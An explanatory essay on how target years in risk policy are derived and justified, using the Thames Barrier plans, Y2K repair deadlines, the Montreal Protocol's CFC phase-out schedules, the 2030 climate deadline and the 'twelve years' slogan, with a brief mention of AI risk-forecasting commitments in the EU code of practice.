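# How specific target years are chosen and justified in climate and technology-risk governance

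## What a target date claims and what can stand behind it

A target date is a year by which someone is supposed to finish an action or respect a limit. Governments, companies and campaign groups set such dates for many dangers: 2030 for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, 2035 for replacing the encryption that protects computer networks, and the end of 2026 for agreeing international rules on artificial intelligence. People usually cite the year without the evidence that led to it. Some dates come from measurements or computer models, some from surveys of experts, and many from diplomacy.

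Naming a year makes a goal more definite. The philosophers Edvardsson and Hansson say in *When is a goal rational?* that goals should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating, each of which is a matter of degree. Some goals work mainly by guiding action, others mainly by motivating people to act at all. A target year can serve either purpose, but a year that suits one may not suit the other. An engineer scheduling a replacement needs the year to be about right, while a campaigner needs it to be near and easy to remember.

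People also take a target date as a factual claim, roughly that it will be too late after that year, but this claim is more complicated than it sounds.

### The four parts of the claim

A "too late after this" date combines a judgment about which harm is unacceptable, a measurable threshold that represents that harm, an estimate of when the threshold will be crossed, and the time needed to carry out the remedy. London's tidal defences illustrate all four well because the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, has published most of its working.

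The harm is a flood in London and the wider estuary, where the defences protect more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. Nobody can schedule work against "a flood", so the agency counts how often it closes the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that shut against high tides. The barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average, according to Brand and Haigh in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The agency explains in *Managing future flood risk and the Thames Barrier* that crews need time to maintain the gates and that the barrier becomes less reliable if it closes too often. Higher river walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides.

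The crossing date is the year in which the world reaches such a threshold. Because that year is uncertain, an honest estimate gives a range with probabilities. Brand and Haigh estimated it with a Monte Carlo model, which simulates many possible futures by randomly varying inputs, in this case including sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow. The model produced minimum, average and maximum projections of closures. Based on these results, the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

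Lead time, the time a remedy takes from decision to full effect, can move a deadline by itself. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan requires a new or upgraded barrier to be working by 2070. The agency kept that date in its ten-year review because measured sea levels were rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But it moved the deadline for choosing the design from 2050 to 2040. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* attributes this change to the extra time needed for planning and approval before construction begins. The time allowed between the decision and a working barrier therefore grew from 20 years to 30, although the sea-level forecast had not changed. Downstream of the barrier, the deadline for higher walls is still 2040, but the agency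 now allows 10 to 15 years to plan them instead of five.

Those downstream walls also have a threshold based on water level instead of a year. *An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) gives the threshold for Southend-on-Sea, near the river's mouth, where the level that the sea has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in any one year should not rise above 5.24 metres. This is a trigger, a measurable condition that creates an obligation whenever it is met. Attaching a year to it requires an estimate of when that level will reach 5.24 metres.

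Measurement cannot determine which harm is unacceptable, and it can only partly determine which threshold should represent that harm. The best-known threshold in climate policy is a limit of 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues call it a political decision informed by science, and add that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target. In their view, it reflects what policymakers of the time thought both tolerable and achievable, so the threshold already included a judgment about feasibility before anyone asked about a target year.

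Knutti and colleagues defend temperature as the thing to measure. Instruments have tracked it for over a century, and it rises roughly in proportion to the carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Greenhouse gas concentrations are also easy to observe, but impacts follow them less closely than they follow temperature, and the record of ocean heat is short. Still, the global average is only loosely related to local harm. In a world 2 °C warmer, some land areas warm by up to 5 °C. Knutti and colleagues ask whether a limit based on the average is acceptable if half the world then lives dangerously, a question that climate models cannot answer.

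### The latest start

The last input is the tolerated chance, the probability of acting too late that the person setting the date is willing to accept. The latest year in which work can begin can then be calculated by subtraction.

*Latest start = the year by which the chance of crossing reaches the tolerated chance, minus the lead time.*

In a hypothetical forecast, a danger has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. Someone who tolerates a 10% chance of being late must finish the remedy by 2030 and, because it takes four years, start by 2026. Someone who tolerates a 50% chance can start in 2034 and finish in 2038. Their deadlines are eight years apart even though they agree on the forecast and on how long the remedy takes. The drawback of starting early is a 50% chance that the remedy will be finished eight years or more before anyone needs it.

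Lead times are rarely certain either. If *T* is the crossing date, *L* the lead time and *p* the tolerated chance, the latest start is the last year *s* for which

P(*T* ≤ *s* + *L*) ≤ *p*.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the remedy is as likely to take eight years as four, that how long it takes is independent of when the danger arrives, and that the chance of crossing by 2034 is 30%. Starting in 2026 then means finishing in 2030 or 2034 with equal probability. The chance of being late is half of 10% plus half of 30%, or 20%, which is double what the cautious planner meant to accept. Large projects rarely finish early, and a planner who uses the hoped-for lead time will get a date that is too late.

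The subtraction is also correct only if the remedy has no effect until it is complete. This is true of a flood barrier, but emission cuts help from their first year, so the climate calculation needs a model. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) built a simple model with random terms, tuned to reproduce the spread of results across the large climate models. For each possible starting year, they calculated the share of simulated futures that stayed under the limit in 2100. Their "point of no return" is the last starting year that kept this share high enough. The share of renewable energy rises by two percentage points a year under the moderate policy and by five under the fast one.

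| Accepted chance of exceeding 2 °C in 2100 | Latest start, moderate cuts | Latest start, fast cuts | Latest start, moderate cuts plus large-scale carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| 10% | 2026 | 2036 | 2033 |
| 33% | 2035 | 2045 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2046 |

These years are out of date as climate advice because the calculation starts from 2015 emissions, but the spread between them is still useful. Under moderate cuts, raising the tolerated risk from 5% to 50% moves the latest start by 18 years. In the cases Aengenheyster and colleagues tested, a 10% error in the most influential physical parameter moved it by at most eight years. The choice of how much risk to accept therefore mattered more than an error of that kind in the physics.

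From the 14% renewable share in the model's starting year, reaching 100% takes about 43 years at two percentage points a year and about 17 years at five. The faster policy takes 26 fewer years but can start only ten years later, because even slow cuts reduce total emissions along the way.

The choice of temperature baseline can also move a deadline by years. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of the late nineteenth adds 0.13 °C to the warming to date. For a 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C with moderate emissions cuts, this moves the latest year to start cutting from 2022 to 2016. Aengenheyster and colleagues call the choice of 2100 as the year for judging whether the limit has been met "necessarily arbitrary", and say that both the threshold and the probability need scientific and political debate.

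Someone has to choose a row from the table. The result is a best-guess date, which is a year chosen by judgment from uncertain evidence, for reasons that can be stated and checked. In the invented case, someone who picks 2026 might argue that the harm is permanent and the remedy cheap. Someone who picks 2034 might answer that the remedy is expensive and that a few more years will sharpen the forecast. Either may be wrong, but critics can see which claims to challenge. Even with wide uncertainty, a date is arbitrary only when nobody can explain why it was chosen over one five years later.

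People tend to lose sight of the reasons for a number as they restate it in new forms. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace one example in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. The 1992 climate treaty promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. That promise became a temperature limit, then a carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given level with a given probability), and finally a count of years remaining, the "twelve years" of 2018. Each conversion made the number more vivid to non-experts but added an assumption they could not see. Asayama and colleagues call the resulting 2030 deadline artificial.

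### Five origins of a year

The years that appear in policy come from five kinds of place.

- Fixed by the thing itself: the danger has its own calendar date, as the year-2000 computer fault did.
- Calculated from a measured quantity: someone extends an observed rate, such as the pace of warming, until it meets a limit.
- Read off a model: simulated futures supply the year, as with the Thames closures.
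- Taken from a forecast: people give probabilities for an event that nobody can model well, such as an AI system reaching some ability.
- Set by negotiation, a meeting calendar or a round number: the parties could agree on it, or a summit falls in it, or it ends in zero.

Many target dates have more than one origin. The Thames deadlines are based on models and monitoring, but all of them, old and new, end in a 0 or a 5.

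Of all policy deadlines, the one for fixing the year-2000 computer fault comes closest to a date that nobody chose. For decades programmers had stored years as two digits to save space, so that "97" meant 1997. The year 2000 would look the same as 1900, and any program that compared, sorted or subtracted dates could give wrong answers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, headed one part of its guide for federal agencies "Immovable Deadline and Fixed Schedule". The date was known, so the only uncertainty was how much lead time the work needed.

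GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) works backwards from 1 January 2000. Testing the repaired systems might take over a year and more than half of the budget, so agencies had to finish repairs by mid-1998. They had to finish the last round of tests, with live data, by autumn 1999, because formal testing finds only 80 to 90% of software errors and the rest turn up in use. By the end of August 1997, half of the 24 main departments and agencies, accounting for about 70% of the expected cost, had not even finished assessing their systems.

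Even the Year 2000 problem had different deadlines for different systems. GAO told agencies to rank their systems partly by "anticipated failure date". Programs that worked with future dates had to handle the year 2000 before it arrived. One that calculated the end of a five-year loan would have had to do so in 1995.

The White House budget office then told agencies to have their systems ready by March 1999, to leave a margin before the fault took effect. In March 1998 GAO warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that at the current pace agencies would not fix all their mission-critical systems in time. Since the final date could not move, agencies had to fix fewer systems or at least prioritise them. But the March 1999 instruction treated all systems alike, and GAO feared that it would draw attention away from the most critical ones, as Route Fifty reported in *GAO* (1998). Agencies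 later reported that 92% of their mission-critical systems had met the goal, though 11 agencies missed it for some of theirs, according to another GAO report titled *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, from April 1999. The programme thus had one deadline set by the fault and another set by management, and only the first was a point after which repairs would be too late.

### Questions to put to any date

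Readers can assess most target dates by asking what the evidence was about, how wide its range was, who chose the point in that range, and whether the choice was disclosed.

The 2035 date in the table above does well on these questions. The evidence concerned simulated temperatures in 2100. With moderate cuts and no carbon removal, the date ranged from 2022 to 2040, depending on the risk accepted. Aengenheyster and colleagues chose the one-in-three risk themselves and stated it in the opening lines of their paper. The Thames date of 2050 does a little worse on the last question because Brand and Haigh describe three projections in their case study without identifying which one produced the year.

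For advanced AI, some of this disclosure is now a written commitment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to justify the level of risk they accept, estimate when they will have a model that passes the next tier of risk, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate is a proper crossing date, and may be a range of times or a probability distribution. A taskforce of signatories has since discussed combining the companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The companies must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, but the same list of commitments doesn't include an estimate of lead time, meaning how long those safeguards take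 to build, which is needed to work out a latest start.

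## Phase-out dates for ozone-destroying chemicals

People who want dated limits on a danger often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), except for use in the chemical industry's own processes. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids because they hardly react with anything near the ground. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this mechanism in 1974.

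The usual lesson from the Montreal Protocol is that scientists knew how much time was left, governments set phase-out dates to match, and the dates worked. Others argue that the first dates were weak and that the treaty worked because governments could easily bring the dates forward.

### The first schedule

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Under its original limits, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, each country had to freeze its production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels starting six months after the treaty entered into force. The limit then fell to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Halons, the bromine gases used in fire extinguishers, were subject only to a freeze. The original treaty set no phase-out date for either group.

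The start of the freeze depended on enough countries ratifying the treaty, and it took effect in July 1989. The two cuts had calendar dates, but the second would go ahead only if it was not overturned by two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption. Any group of countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore prevent a postponement.

Scientists could not yet explain the ozone hole when governments agreed to these years. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was far below its 1960s level, a loss that no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changing winds or solar activity. American research aircraft were still flying into the hole to test these explanations when the delegates signed in Montreal. The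 negotiators had left the hole out of consideration and relied on models that projected a slow, worldwide thinning of ozone over many decades.

### Where the 50% came from

A short calculation shows that halving CFC use would not have stopped the gases from building up. If *C* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount emitted each year and *τ* the average time the gas survives, then

d*C*/d*t* = *E* − *C*/*τ*.

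CFC-12, the main refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the air, so natural processes destroy about 1% of it each year. In the mid-1980s the amount in the air was growing by roughly 4% a year, so annual emissions were about 5% of that amount. Holding the amount steady would have required cutting emissions by four-fifths, to 1%. If emissions had been halved to 2.5%, the amount would still have grown by about 1.5% a year at first. Scientists already had rough values for all these quantities, so the 50% limit cannot have been their estimate of a safe level of emissions.

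The Montreal Protocol was a compromise between the United States, which had first proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs and which preferred a cap followed by a small reduction. Two months before the signing, negotiators still had not agreed which chemicals to cover. The title page of the United Nations Environment Programme's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) has "and other ozone-depleting substances" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

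The final text also contains several concessions to particular countries. Producers could exceed their limits by 10% or 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. Members of a regional economic organisation could meet the consumption limits jointly, which suited the European Community. A country already building CFC factories under national legislation could add their output to its 1986 level if it finished them by the end of 1990, when the Soviet Union's five-year plan ended.

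The availability of substitutes influenced the schedule more loosely. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. That estimate is consistent with a first cut almost six years after the signing, but it would have been equally consistent with one in 1992 or 1994. The years 1993 and 1998 are exactly four and nine years after the freeze, and no published calculation points to those years in particular.

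Atmospheric scientists identified the suspect gases and gave governments the reason to act. Their findings also supported early cuts, because gases that last a century keep destroying ozone long after emissions stop. Negotiators set the sizes and years of the cuts mostly by bargaining, within the limits of what industry thought it could do.

### How the parties change a date

The negotiators knew the evidence was incomplete, and they wrote a revision procedure into the treaty. Article 6 requires the parties (the countries that have joined) to reassess the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990. A change to an existing limit goes through four steps.

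1. Expert panels review the evidence. There are three, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The scientific panel's current review began with a discussion paper in 2024 and went through two rounds of drafts. Its full report is due on 31 December 2026, according to the timetable published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
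3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, the 1987 rules allow a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represents at least half of total consumption. The parties later replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and developed countries.
4. The decision binds every party six months after formal notification, including those that voted against it.

The treaty calls such a change an adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it and is much slower to take effect. The parties agreed to the London Amendment in June 1990, but it did not enter into force until August 1992, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to notes to the treaty text on the legal portal zakonpravo.kz. The adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all parties ten months later, from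 22 September 1993.

Under this procedure, the years in the 1987 text were provisional dates, meaning that they were binding until the parties changed them and came with a timetable for reviewing the evidence and a rule for making changes. The Environment Agency reviews its Thames deadlines in a similar way, but the Protocol has to bind governments that may disagree with one another.

### London and Copenhagen

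New evidence came almost at once from the aircraft, which had found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing. In March 1988 a panel of scientists convened by NASA attributed the hole to CFCs and reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. The adjustment, reprinted in a treaty compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission, allowed 150% of the 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992. Because this period lasted 18 months, the annual rate stayed at 100%. The longer period was meant to move the annual accounting from years starting in July to calendar years. In adopting the full phase-out, the parties gave up a 20% cut due in July 1993, and the first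 cut under the new schedule came in January 1995. They also agreed to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the schedule.

At that meeting, in Copenhagen, governments brought the end date for rich countries forward to 1 January 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. By then, scientists had measured high levels of reactive chlorine over the northern hemisphere too. But the year came from a political commitment, since President George H. W. Bush had already announced in February 1992 that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995.

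The table's final column shows the total each schedule allowed a rich country to consume from 1993 through 1999, as a multiple of its 1986 consumption.

| Schedule | CFC limits for rich countries, as a share of 1986 levels | Total allowed, 1993–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 5.25 years' worth |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 3.45 years' worth |
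| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | 1.5 years' worth |

After 1999 the difference would have kept growing, because the Montreal schedule allowed another half-year's worth every year indefinitely.

Article 5 of the 1987 treaty allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year to delay each step by ten years. Under the London schedule, this meant a freeze in 1999, cuts to 50% in 2005 and 15% in 2007, and a phase-out in 2010. When rich countries brought their own phase-out forward to 1996, developing countries kept the 2010 date, so the gap widened from ten years to 14. Rich countries also agreed in London to pay the extra costs of the switch through a Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone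 Secretariat.

### What the revisions did to the atmosphere

NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022), a guide to the science of the ozone layer, compares the successive agreements on one chart of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine. This measure combines chlorine and bromine, giving bromine more weight because it destroys ozone more effectively. The projections use emission estimates published in 2007. Under the 1987 terms, the total keeps rising steeply during this century, reaching each level a decade or more later than it would with no treaty. It rises much more slowly under the London terms, and first declines lastingly under the Copenhagen terms.

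Measurements agree with the later curves. ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty* reports that the amount of chlorine entering the stratosphere peaked in 1993 and had fallen by 11.5% by 2020. It falls slowly because CFCs last a long time and old refrigerators and insulating foams still leak them.

The ozone layer therefore recovers decades after any phase-out date. According to NOAA's summary of the 2022 scientific assessment, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average across the rest of the world. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) points out that these model projections hold only if current policies stay in place. The next assessment will update them. Its executive summary is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the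 full report for the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress towards those dates. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) reported that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. It quoted a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

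### Did science fix the dates?

The timing of the revisions supports the view that science drove them. Each followed new measurements and went in the direction they suggested. Without the aircraft data and the 1988 findings, a complete phase-out would have been much harder to justify. This evidence helps explain why the dates moved, but not why the new dates were 2000, a round number, and 1996, which a large producer had in effect already chosen.

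The developing countries' schedule shows more clearly that the dates depended on ability to pay as well as on the science. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. If atmospheric need alone had set the dates, the evidence that moved the rich countries' date from 2000 to 1996 should also have moved the developing countries' date from 2010. Their date stayed where it was because they could not afford to move as fast, although they also used much less, so their delay did less damage than the same delay in rich countries would have done.

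This supports the rival explanation that the dates worked because the parties could easily bring them forward. The treaty text confirms that the procedure is simple, since an adjustment needs no new round of ratification. The parties have made such adjustments repeatedly. In 2007 they brought forward by ten years the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs and do less damage to ozone. This time the developing countries' date moved too, from 2040 to 2030.

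The economic half has weaker support. The flood-modelling company JBA Risk notes in *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe* that only a limited number of companies made the chemicals, for a limited number of uses. That made the switch far easier than giving up fossil fuels would be, and it is a reason for caution when people offer the Protocol as a model for climate policy or AI rules. But the switch was not cheap at first. DuPont had said that it needed regulation before substitutes would be worth developing, and the 1987 schedule, though weak, guaranteed a market for them. Governments could adopt the 1996 date partly because they had already committed themselves to the 1998 one. A provisional date can shorten the lead time needed to meet a stricter one, which is an argument for setting it before the evidence is complete.

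Revision has worked less well for a rule that had no date. The parties exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. According to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, by Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), the parties assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. They also expected this use to decline. Instead it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's account of the study, *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, these leaks will delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by seven years (range six to 11), to about 2073. Their date without the leaks would be about 2066, much later than the assessment's 2040 for most of the world. The two dates are probably based on different measures of recovery,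 so the seven years cannot simply be added to 2040.

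## The 2030 climate deadline and the phrase "twelve years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. The Guardian's headline that day was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* (2019) lists this headline with similar ones from Vox and Smithsonian. School strikers, the British protest movement Extinction Rebellion and American supporters of a Green New Deal adopted the twelve-year figure, and 2030 became the best-known deadline in climate politics.

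The IPCC's summary for policymakers contains two separate findings that mention 2030 and a carbon budget equal to about twelve years of emissions. It does not contain the phrase "twelve years". People have often confused the two findings and the budget with one another.

### Two findings about 2030

Governments asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement, the current climate treaty, in 2015. Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, estimated that people had warmed the planet by about 1.0 °C since the late nineteenth century (likely range 0.8 to 1.2 °C) and were adding about 0.2 °C a decade (0.1 to 0.3 °C). If that rate continued, warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to one chance in three that warming would reach 1.5 °C before 2030 or after 2052.

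The middle of the range comes from dividing the remaining 0.5 °C by 0.2 °C a decade, which gives 25 years. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Myles Allen (2019), an Oxford physicist who helped write the report, put the best estimate at around 2040, since the actual rate was slightly higher. He also showed that if warming in 2018 was really 1.2 °C and the rate 0.25 °C a decade, both within the uncertainty, the last 0.3 °C would take 12 years, which gives 2030.

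The other finding comes from pathways, the modelled courses of future emissions that meet a chosen temperature goal. Allen and colleagues looked at pathways with little or no overshoot, meaning that warming peaks less than 0.1 °C above the limit. In these, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 (range 40 to 60%) and reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much as they emit, around 2050 (2045 to 2055). For a limit of 2 °C, emissions fall by 25% by 2030 (10 to 30%) and reach net zero around 2070 (2065 to 2080).

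These are interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the pathways. Unlike the range for the crossing date, they describe the spread of results across a collection of model runs, which depends on which futures research groups chose to simulate. They therefore don't give the probability that a cut of 40% will be enough.

The first 2030 is the early end of a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes, and the second is a target date for action. Convention determined the target year, although the 45% figure came from the models. Lini Wollenberg, a climate researcher at the University of Vermont, told Live Science that the year had been circulating in policy documents for some time, and that it "could have been 2020, 2012 or 2016". Most national pledges under the Paris Agreement ran to 2030, and many of the economic models behind the pathways produce results in steps of five or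 ten years. That made 2030 the obvious year for comparing countries' pledges with the cuts the pathways required.

### Dividing the carbon budget

Because warming follows total carbon dioxide emissions, a temperature limit corresponds to a fixed total. Subtracting past emissions gives the remaining budget, and a division turns it into time:

*Years left = remaining budget ÷ yearly emissions.*

Allen and colleagues estimated that the remaining carbon budget at the start of 2018 was 580 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5 °C and 420 billion for a 66% chance. Emissions were 42 billion tonnes a year, give or take 3 billion. At that rate, the budget would last 13.8 years in the first case and 10 in the second.

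Dividing the remaining carbon budget by current annual emissions assumes that emissions stay level until the budget runs out and then stop at once. If they instead fall in a straight line to zero, they average half the starting rate, so the same budget lasts twice as long. The 580 billion tonnes would last nearly 28 years, until 2045, and emissions would be 43% below their starting level by the beginning of 2030. A straight-line decline therefore gives figures close to the IPCC's 45% cut by 2030 and zero around 2050, although the IPCC measured its 45% from 2010, when emissions were somewhat lower.

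Each year of emissions at the full rate uses as much of the budget as two years of straight-line decline. A year's delay therefore cuts the time left to reach net zero by two years and brings the net-zero date forward by one. If emissions stayed level until 2030, 76 billion tonnes of the budget would remain, and the world would need to reach zero in less than four years.

No model of the world economy can do that. In *The Green New Deal*, an article about the American proposal, Myles Allen (2019) noted that yearly emissions fall by about 2 billion tonnes each year in the fastest pathways. At that rate, emissions take 21 years to fall from 42 billion tonnes to zero, and total 441 billion tonnes over that period. Cuts must therefore start before the remaining budget drops below 441 billion tonnes. The table gives the latest start for each of the report's four central budgets, assuming that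 nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

| Temperature measure and chance of staying within 1.5 °C | Budget from 2018, billion tonnes | Years left at 42 a year | Budget runs out | Latest start at the fastest modelled cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, 50% | 580 | 13.8 | 2031 | 2021 |
| Air temperature, 66% | 420 | 10.0 | end of 2027 | 2017 |
| Air and sea-surface temperature, 50% | 770 | 18.3 | 2036 | 2025 |
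| Air and sea-surface temperature, 66% | 570 | 13.6 | 2031 | 2021 |

One measure uses air temperature everywhere, while the other uses the water temperature at the surface over the oceans, which has warmed a little less than the air above it. For an even chance, the choice of measure moves the latest start by more than four years.

The budgets are also far less certain than a countdown makes them seem. Allen and colleagues gave an uncertainty of plus or minus 400 billion tonnes for how strongly the climate responds to emissions, which is almost ten years of emissions at the 2018 rate. Uncertainty about past warming and about future emissions of methane and other pollutants each contributed plus or minus 250 billion tonnes. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands might reduce the budgets by up to 100 billion tonnes.

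Still, under every row of the table, it was wrong to take "twelve years" to mean that serious cuts could wait until the late 2020s. For an even chance by the first measure, cuts at full speed had to begin by 2021. For a two-in-three chance, the latest starting year had already passed when the report came out.

### The budget in 2026

Emissions did not fall, and the remaining carbon budget has shrunk to a few years of emissions at the current rate. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the world could emit 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and still have a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

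1. Of the 1.5 °C, people had already used up 1.24 °C on average over 2016 to 2025. Another 0.10 °C is set aside for causes other than carbon dioxide, partly because cleaner air removes particles that have been cooling the planet. This leaves 0.16 °C.
2. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so 0.16 °C corresponds to roughly 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
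3. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between the middle of the decade and its end.
4. Effects such as thawing permafrost take away about 7 billion more.

These rounded inputs give about 136 billion tonnes, compared with the published 130 billion. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that lasts a little over three years, until early 2029.

An error of just 0.05 °C in the estimate of past warming would change the remaining budget by about 110 billion tonnes, which is most of it. A smaller correction of this kind has already happened. *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), on the website Climate Change Tracker, which publishes the same data, shows that the budget was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, but past warming had risen less than expected, which nearly offset those emissions. For an 83% chance, the budget was only 30 billion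 tonnes, which at the current rate would have run out in September 2026.

The newest figure comes from another group, the Global Carbon Project. In November 2026, its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and the year's emissions at 43.3 billion, which leaves three and a half years at that rate. The previous edition, Friedlingstein (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, had given 170 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, so this budget fell by less than half a year's emissions. Researchers also revise the emissions figures. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which one of the budget's authors co-wrote, the new edition raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought.

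Asayama and colleagues describe countdown clocks on the websites of Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany that show the time left until the carbon budget runs out. Counting down in seconds is misleading because a data revision can leave the estimated remaining budget unchanged for a year.

The date when the carbon budget runs out also differs slightly from the date when warming reaches 1.5 °C, since past emissions may still cause some further warming and other pollutants warm or cool the planet separately. Forster and colleagues estimated that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, at the start of the range given in 2018. The estimate has moved earlier partly because warming has sped up and partly because current methods put warming in 2017 about 0.1 °C higher than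 the 2018 report did.

### Where "twelve years" came from

Asayama and colleagues trace the phrase "twelve years" to the date of crossing 1.5°C of warming, projected for between 2030 and 2052. That was 12 to 34 years away in 2018, and they take the slogan to be the lower end of that range. In August 2019, Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)* instead traced it to the emissions milestone of a 45% cut by 2030.

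The slogan's wording fits the second account better. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the world had twelve years "to limit" catastrophe, which describes the time available to act. A writer working from the range for when warming would cross 1.5°C would have described the time until that happened, and would have had to leave out the upper end of the range, 34 years. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the member of Congress who did most to spread the number in the United States, said in an April 2019 video that scientists had given the world 12 years to cut emissions in half.

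Roz Pidcock, former head of communications for the IPCC's working group on physical science, told Herr in *Stop the Clock* that 2030 had never been part of the planned message and that its popularity came as a surprise. She remembered the coverage treating 2030 first as a deadline for halving emissions and later as a deadline for saving the world. That order is doubtful, because Ocasio-Cortez told an interviewer in January, three months before the more careful video, that young people felt the world would end in 12 years without action. The October headlines also mentioned catastrophe, so the accurate and apocalyptic versions probably circulated together from the start.

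Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, gave Inside Climate News a plausible account of how the meaning changed. Researchers worked out how much fuel the world could burn, then looked for realistic ways to cut emissions to zero before exceeding that amount. People summarised these plans as a need to be on course by 2030, then as a need to halve emissions in a decade, and finally as "12 years left".

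Asayama and colleagues are right that the crossing date became part of the story. By March 2019 Allen was complaining both about the claim that the world had 12 years before it reached 1.5 °C and about the claim that it had 12 years to act. The carbon budget may also have contributed to the phrase, as dividing the remaining budget by annual emissions gives 10 to 13.8 years, and 12 is about halfway between. But the texts mostly support the emissions milestone as the source. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the wording of headlines and speeches and from Pidcock's memory, and no reporter in these accounts explains the choice.

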